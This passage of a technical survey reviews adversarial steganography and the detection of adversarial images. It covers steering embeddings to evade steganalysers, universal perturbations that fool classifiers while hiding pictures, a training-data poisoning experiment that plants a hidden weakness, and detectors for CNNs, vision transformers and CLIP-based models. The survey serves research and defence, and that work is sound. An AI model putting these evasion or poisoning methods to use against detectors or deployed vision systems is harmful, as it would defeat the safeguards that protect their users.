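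To fix this, they aimed for an output of 50% "cover" and 50% "stego" instead of a confident wrong answer. In a test on 100 images, this reduced a statistical measure of distance from real covers to 40% of its value for ordinary stego images. The original method had raised it to 130%. The retrained steganalyser made more errors on the new images than on ordinary stego images.

### Steering only as much as necessary

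Tang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-Based Adversarial Embedding for Image Steganography*, dealt with the same problem by steering fewer changes. They also call their method adversarial embedding, although it hides the message in the image data and the message is unrelated to the class. The method builds on the usual practice of placing changes where they are least noticeable. Each image value has one cost for raising it by one and another for lowering it, and a code finds a low-cost set of changes that carries the message.

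The sender first embeds the message in the ordinary way and checks the image with a steganalyser. If the steganalyser flags it, the sender starts again, setting aside a random 10% of the values and embedding 90% of the message in the rest. For the values set aside, the sender halves the embedding cost of changes in the direction that favours "cover", doubles the cost of changes in the other direction, and embeds the remaining bits there. If the steganalyser still flags the image, the sender repeats the procedure with 20%, and so on. The receiver extracts the message with the ordinary code and doesn't need to know which values the sender set aside.

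Steering the changes in one direction means more of them are needed to carry the same message, because a change carries the most information when up and down are equally likely. The increase was small in this case, at most 0.2 percentage points in the share of non-zero JPEG frequency coefficients that were changed.

Tang and colleagues used 500,000 grey-scale photographs and trained the target steganalyser on half of them. The steganalyser missed 92.5% of the steered stego images with the shortest messages and 99.5% of those with the longest. At 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient, its overall error rate was 58.5%. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the error to 18.3%, so the gradient's direction caused the effect.

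After the steganalyser was retrained on steered images, its error rate at this message length fell to 25.8%. Ordinary embedding gave about the same error rate, 25.3%, with messages of 0.3 bits per coefficient. Against a steganalyst who knows about the method, a sender can therefore hide a message about a third longer than with ordinary embedding at the same risk. This gain is useful, but much smaller than the gain against a network that hasn't been retrained.

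### When the steganalyst is a black box

The sender needs gradients, which a steganalyst has no reason to provide, but can train a substitute steganalyser to get them. Tang and colleagues tested whether the steered images also mislead other steganalysers, using three that were not involved in the embedding: one neural network and two based on hand-designed statistics. All three did worse on the steered images than on ordinary stego images, even after retraining. In a separate test on uncompressed images, a steganalyser with hand-designed statistics missed 5 to 12 percentage points more of the steered images than of the ordinary ones, while the target network missed every steered image at 0.4 bits per pixel. The perturbation transferred, but most of its effect was specific to the target network.

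*Image Steganography based on Iteratively Adversarial Samples of A Synchronized-directions Sub-image* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method designed to evade both kinds of steganalyser. It divides the image into four interleaved parts and embeds the message in one part after another. It favours changing neighbouring pixels in the same direction, which is known to make stego images harder to detect. If the target network still flags the result, the method embeds one of the parts again, steering the changes more and more strongly until the network no longer flags the image. The paper reports that the images also evade neural networks other than the target.

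Randomizing the positions also matters. When Tang and colleagues steered the same 30% of positions in every image, the retrained neural network became much better at detecting the images, even without being told the positions. Choosing new positions for each image avoided this.

According to *Deep Learning for Steganalysis of Diverse Data Types* (2023), a steganalyst who trains on adversarial stego images doesn't know which settings the sender will use, and the sender can't tune those settings without knowing the steganalyst's training images. Shi and colleagues have treated this as a problem in game theory. Tang and colleagues simulated three rounds in which each side adapted to the other. In the last round, the retrained steganalyser's error rate was 26.9% on images from the first round, 30.6% on those from the second and 27.8% on the newest. Neither side gained a steady advantage over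 the rounds, but every steganalyser made more errors on adversarial stego images than on ordinary ones.

### A universal perturbation that hides a picture

Zhang and colleagues made one perturbation both fool an image classifier and carry a picture for someone else to read. They started from a form of deep steganography in which the encoder never sees the cover image. The encoder turns a secret image S into a faint pattern Sₚ, which the sender can add to any cover C to get C′ = C + Sₚ. The decoder produces an approximation S′ of the secret from C′. When the pattern was used only to hide a picture, S′ differed from S by an average of 3.52 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, and C′ differed from C by 2.37.

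To add the attack, they trained the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss with three terms:

‖Sₚ‖ + β · ‖S − S′‖ + γ · NCE(M(C′), y)

The first term keeps the pattern faint, and the second makes the recovered picture accurate. In the third, M is the classifier under attack, y is the correct label, and NCE is the negative cross-entropy, which falls as the classifier becomes less confident in y. The weights were β = 0.75 and γ = 0.001, and no pixel value could change by more than 10/255, or ten levels. Training needs the classifier's gradients, so this is a white-box attack.

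The fooling ratio is the share of images for which the classifier's answer changes. The table compares the combined perturbation with a universal perturbation that Zhang and colleagues made only for attacking, under the same limit.

| Classifier | Fooling ratio, attack only | Fooling ratio, attack and hiding | Error in the recovered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.4% | 93.8% | 13.6 |
| GoogleNet | 86.0% | 85.0% | 8.9 |
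| VGG16 | 92.6% | 92.7% | 14.2 |
| VGG19 | 94.4% | 95.8% | 11.1 |
| ResNet152 | 86.7% | 90.3% | 11.9 |

Carrying a picture barely affected the attack, and on three of the five networks the combined perturbation did slightly better than the attack alone. The effect on the hidden picture was larger, with an error 2.5 to 4 times as large as with hiding alone. A viewer can still recognise the picture despite this error, but it would probably corrupt a message that has to arrive bit for bit. The loss also has no term for evading a steganalyser, so the perturbation isn't secret in the steganographer's sense.

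### High frequencies as a common cause

Zhang and colleagues use frequency to explain why one perturbation can both mislead a model and carry a message. The high frequencies in an image are its fine detail, where values change sharply between neighboring pixels, and the low frequencies are its smooth areas and broad shapes. Most of the energy in natural photographs is in the low frequencies. A decoder can therefore separate a high-frequency pattern from the cover by ignoring the smooth content, and a classifier that responds strongly to fine detail will respond more to the pattern than to the photograph.

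They tested the decoder by making the encoder only divide the secret image by ten. The decoder learned to restore the image from this faint copy alone but failed when the copy was added to a cover, because the two still had the same frequencies. The cover's frequencies also mattered with the normal encoder. The error in a recovered photograph was 1.85 on covers of a single colour, 3.52 on natural photographs and 98.33 on random noise, which is full of high frequencies.

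For the classifier, they used hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. People mostly see the low-frequency picture. At one cut-off, VGG19 correctly classified 16% of photographs from their low frequencies alone and 23% from their high frequencies alone. On the hybrids, its answer matched the high-frequency photograph 16% of the time and the low-frequency one less than 1% of the time. This cut-off gives the fairest comparison because the low-frequency images at the others were much harder for the network to recognise alone.

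Smoothing the perturbation, either by penalizing roughness or by filtering out high frequencies, lowered the fooling ratio. The roughness penalty also increased the error in hidden pictures. Removing low frequencies did little harm. Without them, a perturbation for VGG19 was much harder to see and still fooled the network on 90.1% of images, compared with 94.4% for the unfiltered version.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a direct link between the two tasks. They ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by how often a universal attack succeeded on them, and again by the error when hiding pictures from them. The two rankings had a cosine similarity of 0.74, which the paper describes as a high correlation. A third ranking, based on how much high-frequency content the classes contain, had a similarity of 0.68 to the first and 0.77 to the second.

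These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't mention subtracting the average rank from each list, which is needed to make cosine similarity equal the usual rank correlation. If the lists simply contain the ranks 1 to 1,000, two unrelated rankings would be expected to score 0.75. The hybrid images and filtering experiments are therefore better evidence for the frequency explanation.

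### The objection from single-image attacks

In 2019, Yin and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not strictly a high frequency phenomenon". They also found that networks can reach high accuracy when trained only on images so blurred that they look like blobs of colour. Other researchers have built adversarial perturbations from low frequencies, and some of the most efficient black-box attacks, such as QEBA, search only those frequencies.

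Zhang and colleagues reply that this work mainly concerns perturbations made for one image at a time. Such an attack can exploit whatever lies closest to that image's decision boundary, whereas a universal perturbation has to overpower thousands of different images. As evidence, they report that in the later layers of VGG19, the response to an image with a universal perturbation had a similarity of about 0.75 to the response to the perturbation alone, so the perturbation acts like a strong image itself. For single-image perturbations, the similarity stayed near zero, because their effect depends on the image they were made for.

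The reply removes the contradiction but limits the explanation to universal perturbations. Even for these, Zhang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they call attacks that work on most images "strictly" high-frequency. Their experiments show that smooth perturbations are weaker under a limit of ten levels, but not what a larger smooth change could do.

### Decoders fixed in advance

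The sender can fit the perturbation to an existing decoder instead of training a decoder together with the encoder, as Ghamizi and colleagues did with ordinary classifiers. The linear layer in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* is a fixed decoder simple enough to work through by hand.

Images vary a great deal in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others, and principal component analysis can rank the 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image accordingly. The decoder multiplies the values along the quietest directions by large factors and adds the results to the values along the most variable ones, which largely determine what the picture shows. Suppose that xᵢ is the cover's value along a variable direction, tᵢ is the value in the secret picture, and K is the factor. The sender sets the matching quiet value to (tᵢ − xᵢ)/K, and the decoder computes

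xᵢ + K · (tᵢ − xᵢ)/K = tᵢ

For example, if xᵢ = 10, tᵢ = 100 and K = 450, the sender needs a quiet value of only 0.2. An ordinary photograph has values near zero in the quiet directions, so the decoder leaves it nearly unchanged. With 1,024 pairs of directions, the decoded picture was indistinguishable from the secret one.

If this layer were placed in front of a classifier, one perturbation would both carry a message and mislead the model. The layer would turn the altered image into the secret picture, and the classifier would then label that picture instead of the one people see. The paper proposes this as a way to contaminate other systems.

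A related experiment used training data to give a classifier a similar weakness. The signal, which people could not see, was a picture of an apple reduced to the directions that hold the last 0.5% of the variance in the training images. Training with this signal in as few as 0.1% of the images made the network extremely vulnerable to it. This attack requires tampering with the training, whereas Zhang and colleagues attacked networks that were already trained.

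These experiments suggest a broader explanation than frequency, because the quiet directions depend on the dataset. In photographs, they are mostly fine detail, which fits the results on universal perturbations. In MNIST, they include border pixels that are always black, and *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* describes a network that changes its answer when one such corner pixel becomes slightly brighter. High frequencies may therefore be useful for attacking and hiding mainly because natural photographs contain very little at those frequencies.

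## Can a test for hidden messages flag an adversarial image?

A test for hidden messages can flag an adversarial image, as long as the attacker doesn't take the test into account. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried increasingly powerful steganalysis methods on adversarial images, starting with a filter of nine numbers and ending with deep neural networks. The best methods caught more than nine in ten images whose changes nobody could see. But those experiments attacked classifiers that are now old, and the detectors researchers have since built for newer models mostly analyze something other than pixels.

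### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. A steganographer changes pixels individually, so a changed pixel tends to differ from those around it. Early steganalysis methods therefore predicted each pixel from its neighbours and examined the residual, which is the actual value minus the prediction. PGD also adjusts pixels individually, and Schöttle and colleagues expected it to leave the same kind of trace.

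The filter comes from the steganalysis literature and covers a block of 3 by 3 pixels. It predicts the centre pixel from its neighbours by adding half the value of each of the four pixels directly above, below, left and right, and subtracting a quarter of the value of each of the four diagonal ones. These weights add up to 1, so the filter predicts flat areas perfectly. In a patch where all nine pixels have the value 0.5, the prediction for the centre is 4 × ½ × 0.5 − 4 × ¼ × 0.5 = 0.5, and the residual, the actual value minus the prediction, is zero. If an attacker raises only the centre to 0.6, the prediction stays at 0.5 and the residual becomes 0.1. If the attacker instead raises all nine pixels to 0.6, the change is three times as large in L2 distance, but the prediction also rises to 0.6 and the residual at the centre stays at zero.

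The detector reduces the whole image to one number, a weighted average of the residuals:

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)

Here n is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the value of pixel i and x̂ᵢ is its predicted value. The weight wᵢ is proportional to 1/(5 + σᵢ²), where σᵢ² is the variance of the pixel's neighbours. Pixels in high-variance areas are hard to predict, so they get less weight. The detector flags the image if p̂ exceeds a threshold.

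The weights are essential because an unweighted average would miss a change to a single pixel. Raising one pixel by 0.1 also spoils the predictions for its neighbours, giving the four adjacent pixels residuals of −0.05 and the four diagonal ones +0.025. Together with the 0.1 at the centre, these add up to zero. The surroundings of the changed pixel are still flat, but each neighbour now has one odd value next to it. On a scale from 0 to 255, the neighbours' residuals therefore get only about a fifteenth of the centre's weight, and most of the signal survives. On a scale from 0 to 1, the constant 5 is so much larger than the variance that all the weights are nearly equal. Schöttle and colleagues do not state which scale they used for this step, so anyone repeating the experiment should check their published code.

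On very large images, an estimator of this kind performs as well as the most powerful possible test for one way of hiding messages. That guarantee does not extend to adversarial examples, which alter images by a different rule.

### Results on handwritten digits

Schöttle and colleagues tested the filter on two MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had published. One was an ordinary network, and the other had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, in this case examples made by PGD with ε = 0.3. They attacked both networks with PGD, using all 10,000 test digits and 50 values of ε from 0.01 to 0.5. That makes a million adversarial images, although the paper gives the total as 100,000. The attacker had white-box access to the network but did not take the filter into account.

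The threshold was the highest value of p̂ among the 50,000 training digits. No unaltered digit exceeded it in any of the tests. The table gives the share of adversarial digits that exceeded the threshold.

| ε | Attacks on the ordinary network | Attacks on the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
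| 0.35 | 100% | 32.0% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

Attacks on the trained network were much harder to detect. Schöttle and colleagues say this is because those attacks change more pixels, and more evenly, so the altered values stay closer to what the filter predicts, as in the patch where all nine pixels rise together. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on initial tests that the paper omits for lack of space.

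The filter also detects only large changes to an image. It caught nothing at ε = 0.05, about 13 levels out of 255, and most attacks on photographs make much smaller changes. A looser threshold would probably have caught more, since the most unusual of 50,000 digit images determined this one.

MNIST also suits the filter better than photographs would. The formula keeps the sign of each residual, so a brightened pixel can cancel a darkened one. Most pixels in a digit image are pure black and can only become brighter, and this flat background also gets the largest weights. In a photograph, PGD can brighten or darken most pixels, so the average could easily end up close to zero.

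### Combining the filter with adversarial training

Schöttle and colleagues then put the filter in front of each network, so the network classified only the images that the filter let through. They counted a flagged adversarial image as a success. The accuracy of this combination never fell below 50% at any ε with the ordinary network, or below 96% with the adversarially trained one. The minimum is the relevant figure because the attacker chooses ε.

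They argue that each defence works where the other is weak. A larger ε lets the attacker push an image further into the wrong region, and eventually even a trained network fails. But a larger ε also moves pixel values further from those predicted from their neighbours. In their tests, the filter started to work at roughly the ε where each network started to fail.

Each defence's contribution to the 96% varied with ε. At ε = 0.30, the filter caught fewer than 5 in 100 images, so nearly all the correct results came from the network. At 0.35, the filter caught 32 in 100, and the network must have labelled at least 64 of the other 68 correctly. At 0.45, the filter alone caught 98.5%. Between 0.30 and 0.45, neither defence would have been enough by itself, so the result depended on using both.

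Schöttle and colleagues overstate the filter's contribution. They report a "perfect separation" of adversarial and unaltered images for the trained network from ε = 0.31 upwards, but their results show a detection rate of 13.7% at 0.33. They may have meant the accuracy of the combination. They presented the experiment as a proof of concept with a very simple method, and suggested that better tools from multimedia forensics would work better.

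### Counting patterns instead of averaging residuals

In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried such tools on photographs, using two sets of features that steganalysts had designed by hand. Both sets count how often certain small patterns occur, so positive and negative residuals don't cancel out.

The smaller set, SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix), dates from 2010. It works in four steps:

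1. Subtract each pixel from its neighbour in each of eight directions.
2. Keep only differences between −3 and 3, which leaves seven possible values.
3. For every pair of successive differences, record how often each value comes third. There are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 such frequencies.
4. Average them over the four horizontal and vertical directions, and separately over the four diagonal ones.

The result is 2 × 343 = 686 features.

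In a row of four pixels that all have the value 100, the differences between neighbouring pixels are 0, 0, 0. If an attacker raises the second pixel to 101, the differences become 1, −1, 0. Lowering it to 99 gives −1, 1, 0. Smooth areas of a photograph seldom contain steps that reverse immediately, but noise produces many of them. The two patterns count towards different features, so an attack that raises some pixels and lowers others increases both features.

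The larger set is the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), published in 2012, which has 34,671 features. It uses 45 predictors where Schöttle and colleagues used one. Some are linear filters, the simplest of which uses the neighbouring pixel's value as the prediction. Others combine up to five linear residuals by taking the smallest or the largest. For example, if a pixel's horizontal residual is 3 and its vertical residual is −1, the minimum is −1 and the maximum is 3. The model rounds all residuals to a few levels and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring residuals appears in the image.

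A classifier then learns which counts are typical of adversarial images. Liu and colleagues used an ensemble that combines the results of many simple linear classifiers, each using a random selection of the features.

### Weighting the pixels an attacker would change

Both feature sets treat all parts of an image alike, but an attack changes some parts more than others. Liu and colleagues therefore estimated how likely an attack was to change each pixel, and gave more weight to those more likely to change.

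For FGSM and its repeated version, IGSM, the estimate uses the gradient. The defender doesn't know which wrong class an attacker would aim for, so the defender computes the gradient for each of 100 randomly chosen classes. The defender then scales the absolute values to between 0 and 1 and averages them to map the pixels that matter most to the network. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the defender runs the attack towards each of the 100 classes and averages the sizes of the changes.

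The weighted rich model uses this map to weight its counts. Normally, every group of four neighbouring residuals adds 1 to the count for its pattern. In the weighted version, the group adds the highest of its four pixels' estimates. A group with estimates of 0.1, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.2 adds 0.8, while a group in an area that attackers leave alone adds almost nothing. Steganalysts introduced this technique in 2014 against steganographers who favour particular parts of an image.

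The defender has to compute the map from the received image, which may already be adversarial. This does little harm, because Liu and colleagues found that the maps for an image and its adversarial version were very similar. A bigger obstacle is that the defender needs white-box access to the classifier and, for Carlini and Wagner's attack, has to run 100 attacks on every image received.

### Results on photographs

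Liu and colleagues chose 40,000 photographs at random from ImageNet and made an adversarial version of each. They attacked VGG-16, a classifier from 2014. They used 25,000 photographs to train the detectors, 5,000 to validate them and 10,000 to test them. The table gives the average of two accuracies, one on normal images and one on adversarial images, so guessing would score 50%. For FGSM and IGSM, it shows results for the weakest attack they tried, which could change each pixel value by two levels.

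| Detector | FGSM | IGSM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 94.6% | 94.1% | 85.2% | 68.7% |
| Weighted SPAM | 97.1% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Rich model | 97.7% | 96.8% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Weighted rich model | 98.1% | 97.1% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Detector based on the network's activations | 83.0% | 78.6% | 59.3% | 52.6% |

The last row shows results for SafetyNet, a detector that examines activations in the classifier's late layers. Liu and colleagues considered it the only earlier defence that offered a fair comparison on ImageNet. It was hardly better than guessing against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

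Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool were the hardest to detect because they look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Weighting helped most against Carlini and Wagner's attack, where it raised SPAM from about 69% to 82% and the rich model from about 90% to 93%. Against DeepFool, it added about 2 percentage points to SPAM and less than 1 to the rich model. Against the two simpler attacks, weighted SPAM did almost as well as the unweighted rich model with a fiftieth of the features.

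Liu and colleagues concede that their method does not work very well on the small images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, which is too few to estimate 686 frequencies, let alone 34,671. Schöttle and colleagues could use MNIST because they estimated a single number.

The main weakness of the experiment is that each detector was trained and tested on the same attack, while in practice the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. Liu and colleagues propose running several detectors side by side, each trained on one common attack, but this would produce more false alarms. In their tests, the four weighted rich models flagged 1.9%, 2.9%, 5.0% and 7.7% of normal images. Rejecting every image flagged by any of the four would discard between 7.7% and 17.5% of normal images, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

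### A failed replication and a stronger detector

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, tried the same idea with newer tools. They criticised the first of the two earlier studies for its rudimentary steganalyser and tiny images, and the second for its outdated classifier and features. They attacked EfficientNet-b0, a newer and more accurate network than VGG-16.

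They compared three detectors: the rich model applied to the brightness of the image, a colour version of the rich model with 18,157 features, and SRNet, a neural network designed for steganalysis. Steganalysis networks avoid the averaging that ordinary image classifiers do in their early layers, because averaging neighbouring values suppresses faint noise.

Bonnet and colleagues trained all three detectors on 15,651 pairs of original and adversarial images. They used only FGSM to make the adversarial training images, but tested the detectors on four attacks, including DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), which searches for changes that are small in L2 distance. They used 1,000 test images and set every detector to a false positive rate of 5%.

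| Attack | Average L2 change, in levels | Rich model | Colour rich model | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 286 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 84 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 186 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

The rich model did far worse than in the earlier study, and Bonnet and colleagues write that they could not reproduce those results. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, part of the gap comes from the choice of threshold. Liu and colleagues' unweighted rich model caught 91% of these images but also flagged 12% of normal ones, more than twice the rate that Bonnet and colleagues allowed. The threshold can't explain the gap for FGSM, where the earlier detector caught 98% while flagging only 2.4% of normal images.

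Bonnet and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, finer attacks and the effect of rounding. The first certainly applies to FGSM. The weakest version that Liu and colleagues used changes every value of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by two levels, which gives an L2 distance of about 776. Bonnet and colleagues increased the change only until the label flipped, and their average distance was 286. Rounding may matter because attacks compute fractional pixel values, which could make adversarial images easier to detect if an experiment doesn't round them. Bonnet and colleagues made sure that their images contained only whole numbers and still fooled the classifier.

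SRNet was the best detector against every attack, catching between 93.3% and 94.8% of the adversarial images. The PGD images had an average L2 change of 84, equivalent to altering about one value in 21 by a single level, or a PSNR of about 61 dB. Schöttle and colleagues' filter had missed every adversarial digit at a perturbation of 13 levels. The images and attacks differed, but the contrast shows that a trained steganalyser can extract much more information from a large colour photograph than a single average can from a small digit.

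### Does adversarial training still help when there is a detector?

An attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector to succeed. PGD fooled EfficientNet-b0 on 88.0% of the images that the network had classified correctly, and SRNet missed 6.7% of the resulting adversarial images. The attacker therefore succeeded with 5.9% of the images.

Bonnet and colleagues also attacked a version of EfficientNet that had been trained with adversarial examples, mainly to make it more accurate. PGD fooled this network less often, on 71.8% of images, and needed larger changes. But SRNet caught only 87.5% of the images that fooled the network, so the attacker got past both defences with 9.0% of all images.

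| Network | Attack succeeds without SRNet | Attack also evades SRNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EfficientNet-b0 | 88.0% | 5.9% |
| Adversarially trained EfficientNet | 71.8% | 9.0% |

Adding a detector helped both networks a great deal, consistent with the results of Schöttle and colleagues. Adding adversarial training to a system that already had a detector did not help in this test. Attacks on the adversarially trained network were harder to detect, as they had been on MNIST, and this time the loss in detection outweighed the gain in robustness.

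The difference between 5.9% and 9.0% is somewhat uncertain with so few test images. SRNet was also trained only on attacks against the ordinary network, and a detector trained on attacks against both versions might close the gap. The claim that the two defences complement each other is therefore sound only in that a robust network benefits from a detector. Designers should measure whether the reverse is true.

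### Attacks that change very little

*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* found that detectors trained on FGSM generalised well to other attacks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space*, found nearly the opposite for the rich model. When they trained it on one attack and tested it on another, many results were around 50%, which is no better than guessing.

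The attacks in their study differed much more in size and shape. PGD could change every value by nearly eight levels, while SparseFool alters only a few pixels. A detector trained on strong noise is unlikely to recognise a handful of isolated changes. The two studies also measured success differently. Bonnet and colleagues adjusted the threshold to give 5% false positives, whereas Chen and colleagues reported plain accuracy, which can drop to 50% merely because the scores for a new attack shift to one side of the threshold.

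The rich model's results varied widely even when it trained on the right attack. Chen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs and ResNet-34, another standard classifier.

| Attack | Rich model | Chen and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 87.2% | 96.1% |
| EAD | 74.8% | 89.2% |
| DDN | 65.6% | 91.5% |
| SparseFool | 53.4% | 98.3% |

EAD (Elastic-net Attacks to DNNs) also favours small or sparse changes. Rich models count patterns over the whole image, so a few altered pixels barely affect the totals.

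DDN was among the hardest attacks to detect in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where it changed images only slightly and PGD made large changes. Bonnet and colleagues' rich model detected DDN more easily than any other attack, but their DDN images had more than twice the average distortion of their PGD images. A detection rate for a named attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the size of the change.

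Chen and colleagues found a second trace that makes up for this weakness. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary changes the image very little, but it leaves the classifier with low confidence in its output. Raising that confidence requires changing more pixels or changing them more strongly, so an attacker who avoids one trace tends to leave the other. Schöttle and colleagues had described a similar trade-off, with the classifier's robustness in place of its confidence.

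Their detector has two branches with the same design. One examines the image and is in effect a neural steganalyser. The other examines the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, which the defender computes by treating the classifier's own answer as the correct label. This gradient tends to be large when the classifier is unsure.

Testing each branch alone confirmed that they are better at detecting different attacks. The image branch was right on 92.2% of images for Carlini and Wagner's attack but only 76.2% for DDN, while the gradient branch was right on 68.5% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 91.1% for DDN. The image branch beat the rich model on both attacks, which agrees with SRNet's advantage in the earlier study. Unlike a pure steganalyser, which needs only the image, the gradient branch also needs white-box access to the classifier.

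### Detectors for current models

The studies above covered networks introduced between 2014 and 2019. Many current systems use vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or vision-language models, which relate images to text. Published tests of the rich model or SRNet on attacks against these newer systems are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the two detectors' detection rates carry over.

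SRNet may no longer be the best steganalyser to try. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) compares eight steganalysers on images that contain whole hidden pictures, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On photographs from the ALASKA#2 collection, SRNet scored 0.509 and 0.501 against the hiding methods StegFormer and DeepMIH, respectively. A newer network, SiaStegNet, scored 0.996 and 0.999, and the rich model scored 0.538 and 0.520. Scores so close to 0.5 can also mean that a network failed to train, a known problem with steganalysis networks. The comparison did not include adversarial images.

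*FeatureLens* (2025) is the recent method most similar to the rich model. It describes each image with 51 hand-made features of frequency, gradients, edges and texture, and passes them to simple classifiers. Like the rich model, it needs no access to the network under attack. Its tests cover FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and some use an attack that the detector was not trained on.

Other detectors use a large model to measure the image. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and captions into vectors and places matching ones close together. Their detector compares an image with ten captions, such as "An image with high-frequency noise", and combines the similarities into one score. Setting it up requires 200 clean images and no adversarial ones. They tested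 it on attacks against four classifiers, including a vision transformer.

This detector had the best average result on three of the four classifiers, ahead of two simple noise measures and an older method based on network features, and came second on the fourth, ConvNeXt-Tiny. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool were again the hardest to detect. A preliminary version that used only distances in CLIP's space had an AUC of about 0.66 for both, compared with 0.94 for FGSM and 0.89 for PGD. Krakover and colleagues compared detection performance with how closely each perturbation follows the structure of the picture. Steganographers similarly hide their changes in detailed areas.

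Most of the newer detectors examine the model under attack. In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) detect attacks from how a vision transformer distributes its attention over an image, and report an AUC above 0.95 for each of six attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare an image with a broad set of general captions and look for unusual patterns in the similarities. They report that the detector kept much of its performance on attacks it had not trained on. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) also tests unfamiliar attacks, and sets its threshold for a 2% false positive rate.

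*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports the lowest false positive rate. Its detector uses features from three depths of CLIP's image network. It flags an image only if the average score of three small models exceeds a threshold and a separate linear classifier also labels the image adversarial. On PGD attacks against CLIP, it caught 99.97% of the successful adversarial images and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal ones. The strongest competing method caught 95.56% with 89 false alarms. At the setting Bonnet and colleagues used, SRNet would raise about 5,000 false alarms on 100,000 normal images.

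The comparison with SRNet is unfair. Wan and Yang let the attacker change every pixel value by up to three levels, so the perturbations were probably much stronger than the ones SRNet faced. They also trained their detector on PGD with the same limit. PGD was the easiest attack to detect in Chen and colleagues' study, where even the rich model reached 99.7%. A direct test would run a modern steganalyser on the same CLIP images at the same false positive rate, and include attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's that minimise the change to the image.

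## Do other traces of image manipulation reveal adversarial inputs?

Some traces do, but mainly when the attacker changes the image a lot. Detectors that examine an image's frequency spectrum recognise strong attacks, such as PGD with changes of up to eight levels per pixel value, but most do little better than guessing against attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model. Several standard forensic tests, including the one for camera sensor noise, seem never to have been tried on adversarial images.

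### Traces left by the camera

Manufacturing imperfections make the elements of a camera's sensor differ slightly in sensitivity. These differences leave a fixed pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), in every picture the camera takes. According to *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020), an investigator estimates this pattern by averaging the noise residuals of many images from the same camera, then compares it with the residual of the suspect image. Pasting in content from another picture removes or damages the pattern in the pasted area.

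An adversarial perturbation should leave the sensor pattern largely intact. *SPN-CNN* (2020) models the pattern as multiplying the image, while other noise adds to it. For example, a pixel that is 1% too sensitive records 101 instead of 100, and 202 instead of 200. An attack adds or subtracts a few levels regardless of the pixel's sensitivity. Testing for the pattern is much like running the linear watermark detector, so changes unrelated to the pattern mostly cancel out. The investigator would probably still identify the right camera and see no sign of tampering. Nobody appears to have published this test on adversarial images.

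Demosaicing leaves a second camera trace. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and the camera calculates the other two from neighbouring pixels, which creates a regular grid of measured and calculated values. *Image Forgery Localization via Guided Noise and Multi-Scale Feature Aggregation* (2024) cites a 2012 method that uses this grid to locate forgeries.

A perturbation should disturb the grid. Suppose the camera calculated a green value of 100 as the average of 98, 99, 101 and 102. If an attack raises that value by two and lowers its neighbours by two, the value is no longer their average. But researchers usually shrink photographs before attacking them, which mixes neighbouring values and can erase the grid. This trace also seems untested on adversarial images.

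### Compression and first digits

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 frequency values, and rounds each value to a multiple of a fixed step. If a step is 10, the corresponding values in the decompressed image cluster around 0, ±10, ±20 and so on. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers typically moves the frequency values off these multiples by about 0.3. An attack that randomly raises or lowers every pixel by one level typically moves the frequency values by about 1, so the clusters become visibly wider.

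This trace should therefore be sensitive to adversarial changes, as long as the investigator has the image at its original size. Audigier and colleagues report a more precise version, called a compatibility test, that locates manipulated blocks even after the image has been JPEG-compressed again. They applied it to forgeries, and nobody seems to have published a test on adversarial images.

The closest experiment is in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain* (2024). The frequency values of natural images formed one peak around zero. Attacks on the pixels flattened the peak, while attacks on the frequency values themselves split it in two. A decision tree trained on these distributions detected adversarial images with 100% accuracy on every network and data set in the study. Tests of other frequency detectors show that such a result depends heavily on the strength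 of the attacks.

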